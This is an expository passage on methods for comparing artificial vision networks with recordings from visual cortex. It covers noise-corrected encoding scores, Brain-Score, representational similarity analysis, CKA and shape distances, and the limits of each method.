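r(ŷ, y) = r(ŷ, s) × √ρ

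Here ρ is the reliability of the recording, the share of the variance in y that comes from s. Researchers estimate it by splitting the repeated showings of each image into two halves, averaging the responses in each half, and computing the correlation r between the two sets of averages across images. Because each half has half the data, r is lower than the reliability of the full average. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this: ρ = 2r / (1 + r). For example, an r of 0.54 gives a reliability of 0.70.

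Suppose an encoding model's predictions have a raw correlation of 0.42 with the responses of a neuron whose reliability is 0.7. A perfect model would score √0.7, or about 0.84, which is the neuron's noise ceiling. Dividing 0.42 by 0.84 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.50, and squaring this shows that the model accounts for about 25 percent of the explainable variance. Without the correction, the result would be 18 percent of the total variance.

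Any error in the estimated reliability makes the result wrong too. If the true reliability were 0.5, the same raw correlation would give 35 percent. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, recommend also correcting for noise in the training data, which makes the fitted weights unreliable. They divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the neuron's consistency and the mapping's consistency. If the mapping's consistency were 0.9, our 25 percent would become 28. Some published scores are correlations and others are squared correlations, so a score of 0.5 in one paper may be equivalent to 0.25 in another.

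### The result that started the field

Before 2014, models of V1 predicted its neurons reasonably well, but nobody had a comparably accurate model of V4 or IT. Yamins and colleagues therefore made a large advance when they reported a network that explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT. How they found the network is as important as this result.

They began with thousands of small networks of one to three layers. Each network's design was set by 57 parameters, including the number of layers and the size of the image region each unit responds to, and its filter weights were random. They drew 2,016 designs at random, found another 2,043 by searching for good object recognition, and found 1,876 more by searching directly for good prediction of IT. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among the random designs and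 0.78 among those from the recognition search. The best networks from the recognition search predicted IT as well as the best ones from the direct search, although the recognition search used no neural data.

Yamins and colleagues then built a more capable network by combining deeper ones, using a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds to choose the combination. Each successive layer of this network predicted IT better than the one before, but the third of its four layers predicted V4 best. That layer accounted for 51.7 percent of the explainable variance across 128 V4 sites, compared with 34.1 percent for the best of the older models. Object categories had predicted IT to some degree but predicted practically nothing in V4. The V4 result is in some ways more impressive than the IT result, because the search had rewarded only the network's final output, yet an intermediate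 layer came to resemble V4, an intermediate visual area.

The finding suggested a programme of research. If networks that recognise better also predict brain responses better, engineers who improve recognition will produce better models of the brain as a by-product.

### Brain-Score

Martin Schrimpf, Jonas Kubilius and colleagues turned this into a public competition in 2018 with Brain-Score, a platform that runs every submitted network through the same tests. The original composite score averaged a network's fit to V4, its fit to IT and its agreement with human behaviour, measured by comparing errors image by image. They introduced the platform as a way to find which network is "most Brain-Like", in the words of their paper's title, and they present a higher composite as evidence that a network is closer to the brain's mechanisms for recognising objects.

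The standard neural test uses partial least squares, a relative of ridge regression. It condenses the layer's activations into a small number of mixtures, chosen because they vary together with the neural responses, and predicts the responses from those mixtures, whereas ridge regression penalises weights. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) gives the settings as 25 mixtures and ten-fold cross-validation, with each neuron's correlation compared with the agreement between halves of the repeats. The choice between the two regressions seems to matter little, since Canatar, Feather and colleagues found in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) that they rank networks in much the same order.

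Neural and behavioural tests are worth combining because a network's behaviour does not fully determine how well it predicts neurons. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reports that networks' behavioural scores correlated at 0.87 with their IT scores and at 0.65 with their V4 scores, so the tests overlap only partly. Combining them also makes it harder for a network to score well by suiting one dataset. However, a high combined score is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because very different networks also score high.

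### Why very different networks score alike

Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks with fMRI recordings from 24 people who looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.2 million and 138 million parameters. Storrs and colleagues predicted how different the responses in human IT were for each pair of pictures, rather than the response of each voxel, but their fitting step does the same job as a regression. They reduced each layer to 100 components, weighted the components to best match the data from one group of people and pictures, and tested the result on other people and other pictures.

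Comparing trained and untrained networks, with and without fitting, separated the contributions of training and fitting. Networks with random weights and no fitting accounted for 12 percent of the explainable variance on average. Either training on object recognition or fitting to brain data alone raised this to about 20 percent, and both together raised it to 48 percent. So more than half of the final score depended on using human brain data to weight the features. Training had given the networks useful features, but not in the proportions found in IT.

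Fitting also removed most of the differences between networks. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 possible pairs of networks differed by more than people differ from one another, and afterwards none did. Suppose two networks contain the same edge detectors, but most of the units in one of them detect vertical edges. Their raw activations will be quite different, but a regression can increase the weights on the rarer detectors until both networks make the same predictions. A method that allows this tests whether the features are present but is barely sensitive to how common they are. This is harmless if the linking hypothesis is about which features IT contains, but it is a problem if the hypothesis is that a certain training regime produces the same mix of features as IT.

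Larger comparisons have produced similar results. Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, compared 72 networks across 16 visual regions and found that even large differences in architecture had very little effect on the fit to human fMRI, while the training task had a clear effect. Some of the networks lacked convolution, the feature that earlier researchers had thought most brain-like. A 2024 study by the same group, as Höfling and colleagues summarise it, again found that vastly different architectures reach similar scores, and that the variety of images a network has trained on is the most consistent influence on those scores.

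One explanation is that the networks have learned much the same thing. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or separate patterns of variation in how networks respond to images. Some dimensions recurred across networks despite differences in architecture, task and training data, and these shared dimensions also best matched the human brain. Chen and Bonner could reduce a network to fewer than ten of them with little loss of similarity to the brain. If they are right, the benchmarks mostly measure what all competent vision systems have in common. That would be a discovery about vision, but the benchmarks would then be little help in deciding which network is the better model, because the features that distinguish networks contribute little to the score.

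Training on a visual task may not be necessary to predict brain responses. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks that learned only from fMRI responses and predicted new ones about as well as the best task-trained networks. The paper uses prediction only to check that the model works, and uses other analyses to learn what the voxels respond to.

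### What determines the score

Canatar and colleagues worked out mathematically which properties of a layer make a ridge regression succeed. Their starting point is the matrix XXᵀ, which records how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of images. It can be written as a sum:

XXᵀ = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … + λ_P v_P v_Pᵀ

Each eigenvector vᵢ is a pattern across the images. It might, for example, be high for animals and low for vehicles. The eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the layer's activity follows that pattern. Now let Wᵢ be the share of the neural responses' variance that follows the same pattern. After training on p images, the expected error on new ones, as a share of the total variance, is

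E(p) = W₁E₁(p) + W₂E₂(p) + … + W_P E_P(p)

with

Eᵢ(p) = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

The eigenvalues, α, and p determine κ and γ, which are the same for every pattern. Eᵢ shrinks as pλᵢ grows, so the regression learns the layer's strong patterns from a few images but needs many images to learn its weak ones. A layer predicts brain responses well if its strong patterns also account for most of the brain's activity.

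Suppose a layer has only three patterns, and the regression leaves errors of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 on them. If those patterns account for 70, 20 and 10 percent of the variance in the brain responses, the total error is 0.07 + 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.24. Another layer might have the same three eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, so that its patterns account for 20, 20 and 60 percent of the variance. Its total error is 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.64.

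This example bears on a dispute about dimensionality. The effective dimensionality of a layer is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². It equals 10 if ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and is close to 1 if one eigenvalue is much larger than the others. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported in 2022 that networks with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict visual cortex better. This may be because the brain itself uses a rich, high-dimensional code. Alternatively, a layer with many strong patterns may score well whatever it computes, because it gives the regression more patterns to combine. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues have taken the sceptical side, arguing that searching for high regression scores may not identify good models of the brain.

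Canatar and colleagues argue in reply that dimensionality only partly explains prediction error. The two layers in the example have the same eigenvalues, and therefore the same dimensionality, but very different errors. They tested 516 layers from 32 networks on recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. Their formula closely matched the errors of the actual regressions, but effective dimensionality did not correlate well with those errors.

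A further experiment combined the eigenvalues of one network with the alignments Wᵢ of another. For IT, it paired a trained network with a copy that had random weights. Combinations that used the trained network's alignments had low error, whichever network's eigenvalues they used. Training had therefore improved the prediction of IT by making the network's patterns more like the brain's. The random copy's eigenvalues fell off much faster, but this difference in dimensionality did not explain its poorer score.

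When Canatar and colleagues mixed early and late layers in the same way for V1, the eigenvalues instead accounted for the difference, and the alignments hardly mattered. Dimensionality can therefore affect a brain score, so a researcher who finds that one network scores higher than another needs to check whether dimensionality or alignment is responsible.

Other evidence counts against the idea that more dimensions are always better. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* found no significant correlation between the number of features in a layer and its IT score, but a modest one with its V4 score. The number of features is only a rough guide to effective dimensionality, however. Storrs and colleagues found that cutting each layer to 100 components improved the match to IT, and that in the one network they examined closely, the benefit of extra components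 levelled off by 50. But their 62 pictures were too few to reveal a very high-dimensional code, so a larger experiment might still find that more dimensions help.

The theory implies that layers with equal scores can fail in different ways. An error of 0.3 might come from a single pattern that the layer misses badly, or from ten patterns that contribute 0.03 each. Canatar and colleagues found a milder case of this in adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered to fool them. These networks predicted IT about as well as ordinary ones, but their errors came from fewer patterns. The theory also implies that the ranking of networks can depend on the number of images. A layer whose useful patterns are weak will do poorly in a small experiment but may outperform other layers in a large one. The theory assumes noiseless responses, and the V1 and V2 recordings covered only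 135 images, so its predictions are less reliable for those areas.

### Recognition accuracy and neural fit come apart

The networks used to find the 2014 correlation were shallow and, by later standards, poor at recognising objects. Engineers soon built much better ones, but on Brain-Score, fit to brain responses rose with ImageNet accuracy only up to a point and then levelled off, instead of continuing to improve as expected. Storrs and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy and fit to human IT, but they tested only nine networks, too few to rule out a moderate relation.

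*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that networks' fit to IT fell as their accuracy on ImageNet rose. The study compared 135 networks with recordings from two parts of IT, made while monkeys viewed natural images, using the Brain-Score regression with the best layer of each network. Additional training that aligns a network's object representations with those of people partly restored the fit, which suggests that the decline comes from what the newer networks learn and not from accuracy as such.

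Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. A regression gives credit for predicting any part of a neuron's response, including parts that are useless for telling objects apart. Qian and colleagues wanted to compare only what matters for a decision. Their method works on two categories at a time, such as cars and chairs:

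1. They reduce each system's responses to 25 components.
2. They find the direction in that space that best separates the two categories.
3. They project each image onto it. The resulting number, the decision variable, says how car-like or chair-like the image is for that system.
4. Within each category, they correlate the decision variables of the two systems across images, and average over all pairs of categories.

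Two systems could each classify 95 percent of the images correctly and still have a correlation near zero, if the chairs that are borderline for one are clear cases for the other. Qian and colleagues correct for noise by splitting each system's neurons or units into two halves and dividing the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system, on the same principle as the correction above.

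They used recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images in the eight categories that Yamins and colleagues used. The monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at 0.57. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to correlate less with the monkeys (r = −0.70). Neither adversarial training (0.27) nor training on much larger collections of images (0.24) raised the correlation.

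One reason for caution is that the data come from only two animals, which passively viewed pictures of things like boats and tables that may mean little to a monkey. Another is that Qian and colleagues took every network's activations from the layer just before the output. Storrs and colleagues had found that similarity to human IT peaks between half and three quarters of the way through a network and drops sharply near the end, where training forces the network to sort images into a thousand fixed categories. If more accurate networks have more specialised final layers, this choice of layer could produce part of the decline. It can't explain the 2023 result, which used each network's best layer.

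The most cautious interpretation is that recognition accuracy predicted neural fit well among weak networks but no longer does among strong ones. Even a plateau in fit would undermine the hope that engineering progress automatically produces better brain models. Whether fit declines as accuracy rises further seems to depend on the measure and the recordings.

Scale may still help even if higher accuracy brings little improvement in predicting brain responses. Published networks usually differ in accuracy, size, training data and objective all at once, so comparing them cannot easily separate the effects of each. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained their own family of networks to vary these factors one at a time. DINOv3 learns from images without labels, so they could train versions on satellite and biological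 images as well as everyday photographs. Size, amount of training and type of image each affected similarity to human brain recordings, and the largest networks trained on everyday, human-centred photographs were the most similar. This seems to conflict with Qian and colleagues' finding that richer training data did not help. The two studies differ in species, measure and training objective, and nobody has yet shown which difference is responsible.

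### The benchmarks in 2026

In September 2026, the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard was a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses this network to show that a score depends only loosely on a network's design. The researchers gradually changed the network's weights along directions that left its function the same. By choosing changes that raised or lowered its IT score, they could move the score anywhere between 0.618 and 0.719, a range about as large as the difference between architectures. Much of this range was specific to the images and recording sites used to choose the changes, but a range of 0.039 remained on images and sites that had not been used.

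A linking hypothesis about a layer concerns internal states, so a score can reasonably change when those states change. But two versions of the same network can differ in score by a few hundredths, so a lead of that size on a leaderboard is not enough to infer, as people usually do, that one network's architecture or training objective is closer to the brain's than another's.

Scores on the older datasets also have little room to improve. Feather and colleagues estimate that current networks predict the standard IT recordings about 90 percent as well as one monkey's brain predicts another's. Höfling and colleagues found that in almost every visual region they tested, the best networks predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did. Several networks were effectively tied for first place in most regions. The leaders included V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting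 hidden parts of videos; CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions; and a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes.

Even a network built to predict neural responses can differ internally from the brain. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading model of mouse visual cortex, trained on recordings from mice, by testing its units much as a physiologist would test neurons. The model's early stages contained a group of highly active units that responded alike to every stimulus, unlike any cells in the retina. Activity in the mouse retina already separates the test patterns well, whereas the model separated them clearly only at its later, recurrent stage. Its final stages reproduced the variety of real neurons by mixing many specialised feature maps.

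Harder tests may again show differences between the networks. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) points out that researchers usually fit and test an encoding model on the same kind of image, such as photographs of objects, although a correct model of a neuron should predict its response to any image.

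## Comparing the geometry of representations

An encoding model has to learn a weight for every unit in a layer, and this fitting can account for much of its score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this fitting. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* because nobody knows which unit in a model corresponds to which neuron or voxel. The same problem arises when comparing fMRI with electrode recordings, or a person with a monkey. RSA measures how different each system's responses are to every pair of stimuli, then tests whether the pairs that are similar in one system are also similar in the other.

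### How RSA works

Suppose an experimenter shows four pictures to an animal while recording from three neurons, and runs the same pictures through a network layer with two units. The (invented) responses are:

| Picture | Three neurons | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6, 5, 1 | 8, 2 |
| Cat | 5, 6, 1 | 6, 3 |
| Car | 1, 2, 6 | 1, 9 |
| Chair | 2, 1, 4 | 2, 8 |

For each pair of pictures, we calculate the distance between the two responses. The neurons' responses to the dog and the cat differ by 1, 1 and 0, so the squared distance is 1² + 1² + 0² = 2. Four pictures make six pairs:

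| Pair | Brain | Rank | Model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Car, chair | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog, chair | 41 | 3 | 72 | 5 |
| Cat, chair | 43 | 4 | 41 | 3 |
| Cat, car | 57 | 5 | 61 | 4 |
| Dog, car | 59 | 6 | 98 | 6 |

Researchers usually arrange these dissimilarities in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table with a row and a column for each stimulus. The diagonal entries are zero and the entries above the diagonal mirror those below it, so n stimuli give n(n − 1)/2 dissimilarities, one for each pair.

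The last step is to correlate the two sets of entries. The differences between the ranks are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 8, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35), or 0.77. Another common choice is Kendall's tau-a, which is the number of pairs of entries that are in the same order in both matrices, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60.

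Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because measurements such as fMRI may stretch large and small distances by different amounts. They prefer Kendall's tau-a when some of the models predict ties, because other rank correlations can score a model that only sorts stimuli into categories higher than the true model. Researchers also choose how to measure distance. Many studies use one minus the correlation between two response patterns, which is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together and 2 for exact opposites.

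The brain in this example has three neurons and the model has two units, but both matrices have six entries, so we can compare them without matching units to neurons. We still need a linking hypothesis. In *Comparison of Deep Neural Networks to Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, Cichy and colleagues (2016) hypothesize that if the brain represents two images similarly, the model should too. This resembles Teller's Similarity family, with model states in place of sensations. The hypothesis let them compare each layer's matrix with an fMRI matrix for each brain region and an MEG matrix for each millisecond.

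The hypothesis also assumes that the recordings preserve the distances in the full population of neurons, which is roughly true if the recorded neurons are a random sample, and that the model has the right features in the right proportions. RSA does not adjust any weights, so a feature that many units carry counts for more than one that few units carry. RSA therefore tests a more specific claim than regression.

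### Centred kernel alignment and shape distances

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities instead of dissimilarities. Let X be the table of one system's responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and subtract the mean from every column. The matrix K = XXᵀ then records how similar the responses are for each pair of stimuli. If L is the same matrix for the other system, linear CKA is

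CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs i and j. The result lies between 0 and 1. For the four pictures it is 0.97, compared with 0.77 for Spearman's correlation and 0.60 for tau-a. CKA is so high because it uses the sizes of the numbers, and both systems make one large distinction, between animals and objects. The rank correlations give the smaller disagreements more influence.

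CKA can also be high for reasons other than similar geometry. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that it rises towards its maximum when there are few stimuli and many units, as in most brain data. The sums used to compute CKA include each stimulus's similarity to itself, which is very high in both systems, and in such data these trivial entries can dominate.

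Procrustes analysis treats each system's responses as a cloud of points, one per stimulus, and tries to lay one cloud on top of the other. After centring both clouds and scaling them to the same overall size, it finds

d(X, Y) = the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations Q

with reflections allowed as well. If one system has fewer units, we add columns of zeros. The procedure resembles a regression that can turn a layer's axes but cannot stretch them. Alex Williams and colleagues developed it into a family of shape metrics. Some members first whiten the data, which means rescaling them until they vary equally in every direction.

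These metrics are true distances, so they obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. One minus CKA does not obey it. Suppose layer A separates only animals from objects, layer C separates only large things from small ones, and layer B makes both distinctions equally strongly. If the stimuli are balanced, B has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the others, while A and C have a CKA of 0 with each other. One minus CKA is then 0.29 from A to B and 0.29 from B to C, but 1 from A to C, which is more than their sum of 0.58. The triangle inequality matters if a researcher wants to draw a map of many networks and brains or sort them into groups.

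| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores scaling of the whole system? | Ignores any invertible linear map? | True distance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RSA with correlation distances | Not in general | Yes | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | No, but its arccosine is |
| Procrustes distance, sizes equalised | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shape distance after whitening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

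Correlation distances are an exception in the second column because they subtract each pattern's average across units, and a rotation changes that average.

### Generalising to new people and new images

A researcher who finds that one network matches IT better than another usually wants the result to hold for people and images outside the experiment. Testing whether the difference is consistent across participants addresses only whether it holds for other people. Generalization to other images is harder to test because the entries of the matrix are not independent. An experiment with 96 images yields 4,560 pairs, but replacing a single image would change 95 of them.

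Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, treat the images as a random sample too. They use the bootstrap: they repeatedly draw a new set of images from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score each time. The spread of these scores estimates how much the score would vary with new images. When an image appears twice in a draw, they leave out its distance from itself.

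Resampling people and images together goes wrong in an unexpected way. The true variance of the score has three parts:

σ² = σ²(people) + σ²(images) + σ²(noise)

The obvious double bootstrap, which resamples both people and images, counts the noise three times, because each resampling includes the noise and the noise also has its own term. Suppose people contribute 1 to the variance, images 2 and noise 3. The true variance is 6, but the double bootstrap gives 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, so a researcher would miss real differences between models. Resampling only people gives 1 + 3 = 4, and resampling only images gives 2 + 3 = 5. Schütt and colleagues combine the three results as 2 × (4 + 5) − 12, which gives the correct 6. If a model has adjustable weights, they fit the weights on some people and images and test them on different people and different images.

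*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) resamples only the images and keeps the participants fixed, so its confidence intervals apply to new images shown to the same people. Resampling also cannot correct a biased choice of images. If every glossy object in an experiment is round, every glossy object in each bootstrap sample will be round too.

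### An early success

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used RSA to compare 37 model representations with IT. The smallest had 99 units and the largest 2.9 million, so fitting a regression to each would have required far more data than were available. The IT data were fMRI responses to 96 colour images of isolated objects and recordings from two monkeys for 92 of the same images.

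Of these representations, 27 came from older models. Some imitated the ventral stream, others used features designed by engineers, and none had learned from more than 884 labelled images. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also tested the eight layers of a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. These are the tau-a correlations with human IT:

| Representation | Correlation |
|---|---|
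| Best single older model | 0.14 |
| All 27 older models combined | 0.17 |
| Deep network, layer 1 | 0.03 |
| Deep network, layer 7 | 0.24 |
| Deep network, layer 8 (category scores) | 0.13 |
| Deep network, remixed and reweighted | 0.38 |
| Noise ceiling | between 0.26 and 0.48 |

The older models failed mostly because they did not separate categories strongly enough. In human IT, human and animal faces form one cluster, although they look very different, and living things are separated from non-living things. These category divisions explained 40 percent of the variance in the human matrix but less than 16 percent in any older model's matrix.

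For the remixed version, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used separate images to train three linear classifiers on layer 7 to detect living things, faces and bodies. They then fitted one weight for each layer and each classifier, and tested the fit on images left out of it. The remixed version also correlated at 0.40 with monkey IT, although they had fitted the weights to human data. The same procedure did not help the older models, whose score fell slightly to 0.13. So the procedure could emphasise features a model already had but could not add missing ones.

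Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte write that the remixed network "fully explained" their data, meaning that its score reached the noise ceiling. This ceiling is wide and fairly low, so cleaner recordings might still reveal a difference. They also suggest that explaining IT requires training with category labels. But the deep network differed from the other models in depth and number of training images as well as in supervision, and Raugel and colleagues have since found that networks trained without labels can resemble human brain recordings.

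The classifier for living things outputs a single number per image, and that output alone correlated with human IT at 0.25, about as well as the whole of layer 7. A representation could therefore score well on these images by getting one distinction right.

### How unlike systems can look alike

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that two systems can have strongly correlated similarity matrices even when they represent objects differently. In its simplest case, two systems receive the same pair of input features. In one system, the similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between their inputs, and in the other it depends on the angle between them. For a set of birds and bicycles, distance and angle happen to agree, so the two systems' matrices correlate strongly. For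 a set of dogs and aeroplanes they do not, and the correlation is low. The paper calls the strong correlation between different systems a mimic effect, and the change in correlation between image sets a modulation effect.

They then produced the same effects in real networks. They trained one network normally to sort small photographs into ten categories. For another, they added a single pixel to each photograph, in a position that indicated the category. They chose the positions so that categories the first network represented as similar had pixels close together. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. Its accuracy was perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the two networks scored about as similar as two normally trained ones. When the positions were unrelated to the first network's matrix, the score was much lower.

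The next experiment used recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex in place of the first network, and a small patch in place of the pixel. A network that relied only on the patch matched IT as well as one trained on ordinary photographs and then on the experiment's own images.

The result is striking, but Dujmović and colleagues deliberately designed the patches using the monkeys' own matrix. The monkeys had also seen the images without patches, and the network scored low when given those same images, so an ordinary comparison would have revealed the problem. Dujmović and colleagues argue that something similar happens by accident, because most image sets are hierarchical. Dogs and cats, for example, resemble each other more than either resembles a ship in shape, colour and texture. In a final simulation, they arranged the pixels to follow only such a hierarchy, with living things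 at one end of the picture and objects at the other, and they report that misleadingly high scores are plausible in this case too. The images came from the same kind of set that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used.

RSA can also make similar systems look different. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained many small networks to output two features of their input, some easy and some hard. An easy feature might be a weighted sum of the inputs, and a hard one might be whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. Under RSA, two networks that both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy ones, so a researcher relying on the scores would have grouped the networks wrongly.

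Euclidean distances depend on variance, and networks do not give all features equal variance. Suppose an easy feature moves the activations between −3 and 3, and a hard one moves them between −1 and 1. A difference in the easy feature then adds 36 to the squared distance between two stimuli, while a difference in the hard one adds 4. The distance matrix therefore mostly reflects the easy feature, even though a later layer can read out both.

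### Why measures disagree

Two reasonable measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose the activity of a brain area follows three independent patterns across images, all equally strong. Model A contains all three, but two of them have a twentieth of the variance of the third. Model B contains two at full strength and lacks the third. With enough images and no noise, a regression explains 100 percent of the brain area's variance from model A and 67 percent from model B. CKA is 0.63 for model A and 0.82 for model B. Model A does better on the regression because it contains every pattern, while model B has the higher CKA because the relative strengths of its patterns are closer to those in the brain area.

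Such disagreements are common, and Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) look for a way to settle them in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They judge a measure by whether it can tell apart networks that behave differently, rather than networks with different designs, as most earlier studies had done. They chose this standard because neuroscientists usually read similar representations as a sign of similar function. It is sensible for claims about behaviour but less useful for claims about mechanism.

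*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) goes further, arguing from this disagreement that each measure matches the network to the brain by picking out a different mechanism, and that nothing within RSA determines which mechanism matters for recognising objects. This seems right if researchers choose a measure by convention, but they have a reason to prefer one if they have said in advance whether their hypothesis concerns the presence of features or their proportions.

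### Changing a network without changing its score

Every measure in the table except RSA with correlation distances is unaffected by rotations, yet a rotation can completely change what each unit responds to. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in trained networks. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits, and in some runs they added a term to the loss function that pushed units preferring the same digit to respond alike. Units in the ordinary networks gave graded responses to several digits, whereas the added term produced groups of units that specialised in particular digits.

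The study used 20 ordinary and 20 altered networks, all trained to classify digits. Both kinds classified about 98.5 percent of digits correctly. The altered networks were as similar to ordinary ones by RSA (0.961) as ordinary ones were to each other (0.958). CKA was 0.976 in both cases, and Procrustes scores did not differ significantly either. But the altered networks routed each digit through more specialised pathways, and they were somewhat worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28 percent correct, compared with 32 percent for ordinary networks).

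At the strongest setting Bertram and colleagues tried, RSA fell to about 0.90 and CKA to 0.94. The experiment also used one small network, and the added term changed several things at once, including how sharply the units were tuned. Still, it shows that two sets of networks can differ in organisation and slightly in behaviour without these measures detecting the difference.

Bertram and colleagues found something similar in recordings from the mouse retina and V1. A well-chosen 5 percent of the neurons nearly matched the full population's score on every measure, and for RSA and CKA even a random 5 percent came close. This helps experimenters, whose electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of an area, but it also means that they can infer little from a high score about what the remaining neurons do.

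### Remedies

Few researchers would now infer matching circuits from matching matrices. Bertram and colleagues themselves say that nobody intended RSA, CKA or Procrustes analysis to show that circuits match, and Dujmović and colleagues accept that many authors write "similar representations" as shorthand for similar geometries. Schütt and colleagues interpret the geometry more modestly, saying that the distances, after allowing for noise, capture what information any linear readout could extract. A match then suggests that later stages could draw the same distinctions about equally easily in both systems, at least for the images tested.

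The most direct remedy for confounds is to choose better images. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) call for studies that manipulate images for theoretical reasons. If shape and glossiness are correlated in an image set, the experimenter can add matte balloons and glossy boxes. A system that responds to shape and one that responds to gloss will then produce different matrices. This approach uses the modulation effect to tell the systems apart, but it only works for confounds that someone has thought of.

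Reweighting addresses the problem of proportions. With squared Euclidean distances, the matrix of a weighted set of features is a weighted sum of their separate matrices,

D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_mD_m

where no weight is negative. Fitting the weights to brain data can bring out a feature that is present but faint, such as the hard ones in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. In the example with four pictures, setting the first unit's weight to zero raises Spearman's correlation from 0.77 to 0.88. With only six entries that improvement may mean nothing without a test on held-out data. Reweighting also gives up part of what made RSA different from regression, including, as Storrs and colleagues found, most of its ability to tell networks apart.

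Two networks can solve a task with the same features but carry different numbers of copies of each, and their raw matrices can then differ by any amount. *Contravariance Theory* proposes a way to handle these differing proportions without fitting them to the brain, which is to put each network into a standard form before the comparison, removing the parts of the representation that are irrelevant to the task. After this step, RSA scores correlate with ridge regression scores. The method suits hypotheses about which features a task requires, but it would be the wrong choice for anyone who also wants to explain how many neurons are devoted to faces.

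None of these changes would have detected the specialists in the digit networks. To detect them, Bertram and colleagues apply the idea behind RSA to units instead of stimuli. They measure how differently each pair of units responds across all the stimuli, then test how well the arrangement of units in one network can be fitted to that in another. On this measure, similarity to ordinary networks fell from 0.96 to 0.50 in the altered ones. The method also sorts cells in the mouse retina into their known types. They have not yet tested it on a model and a brain whose circuits are known to differ.

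## Checking the methods against known answers and other brains

Nobody knows a brain's circuits well enough to tell whether a comparison method has picked the right model of them. But researchers can inspect every part of an artificial network, so they can put one in the brain's place and check whether the method identifies it, a test called model recovery. This test also helps them estimate how likely a model is to fit well when its mechanisms differ from those of the network it is compared with.

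### A known network in the brain's place

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) first scored 15 networks on Brain-Score's monkey recordings. The scores differed very little in V4 and IT, with standard deviations of 0.023 and 0.016. In V1, one family of networks, whose first stage copies known properties of V1 neurons, scored clearly higher than the rest. Either the other networks are about equally good models of the brain, or the method cannot distinguish them.

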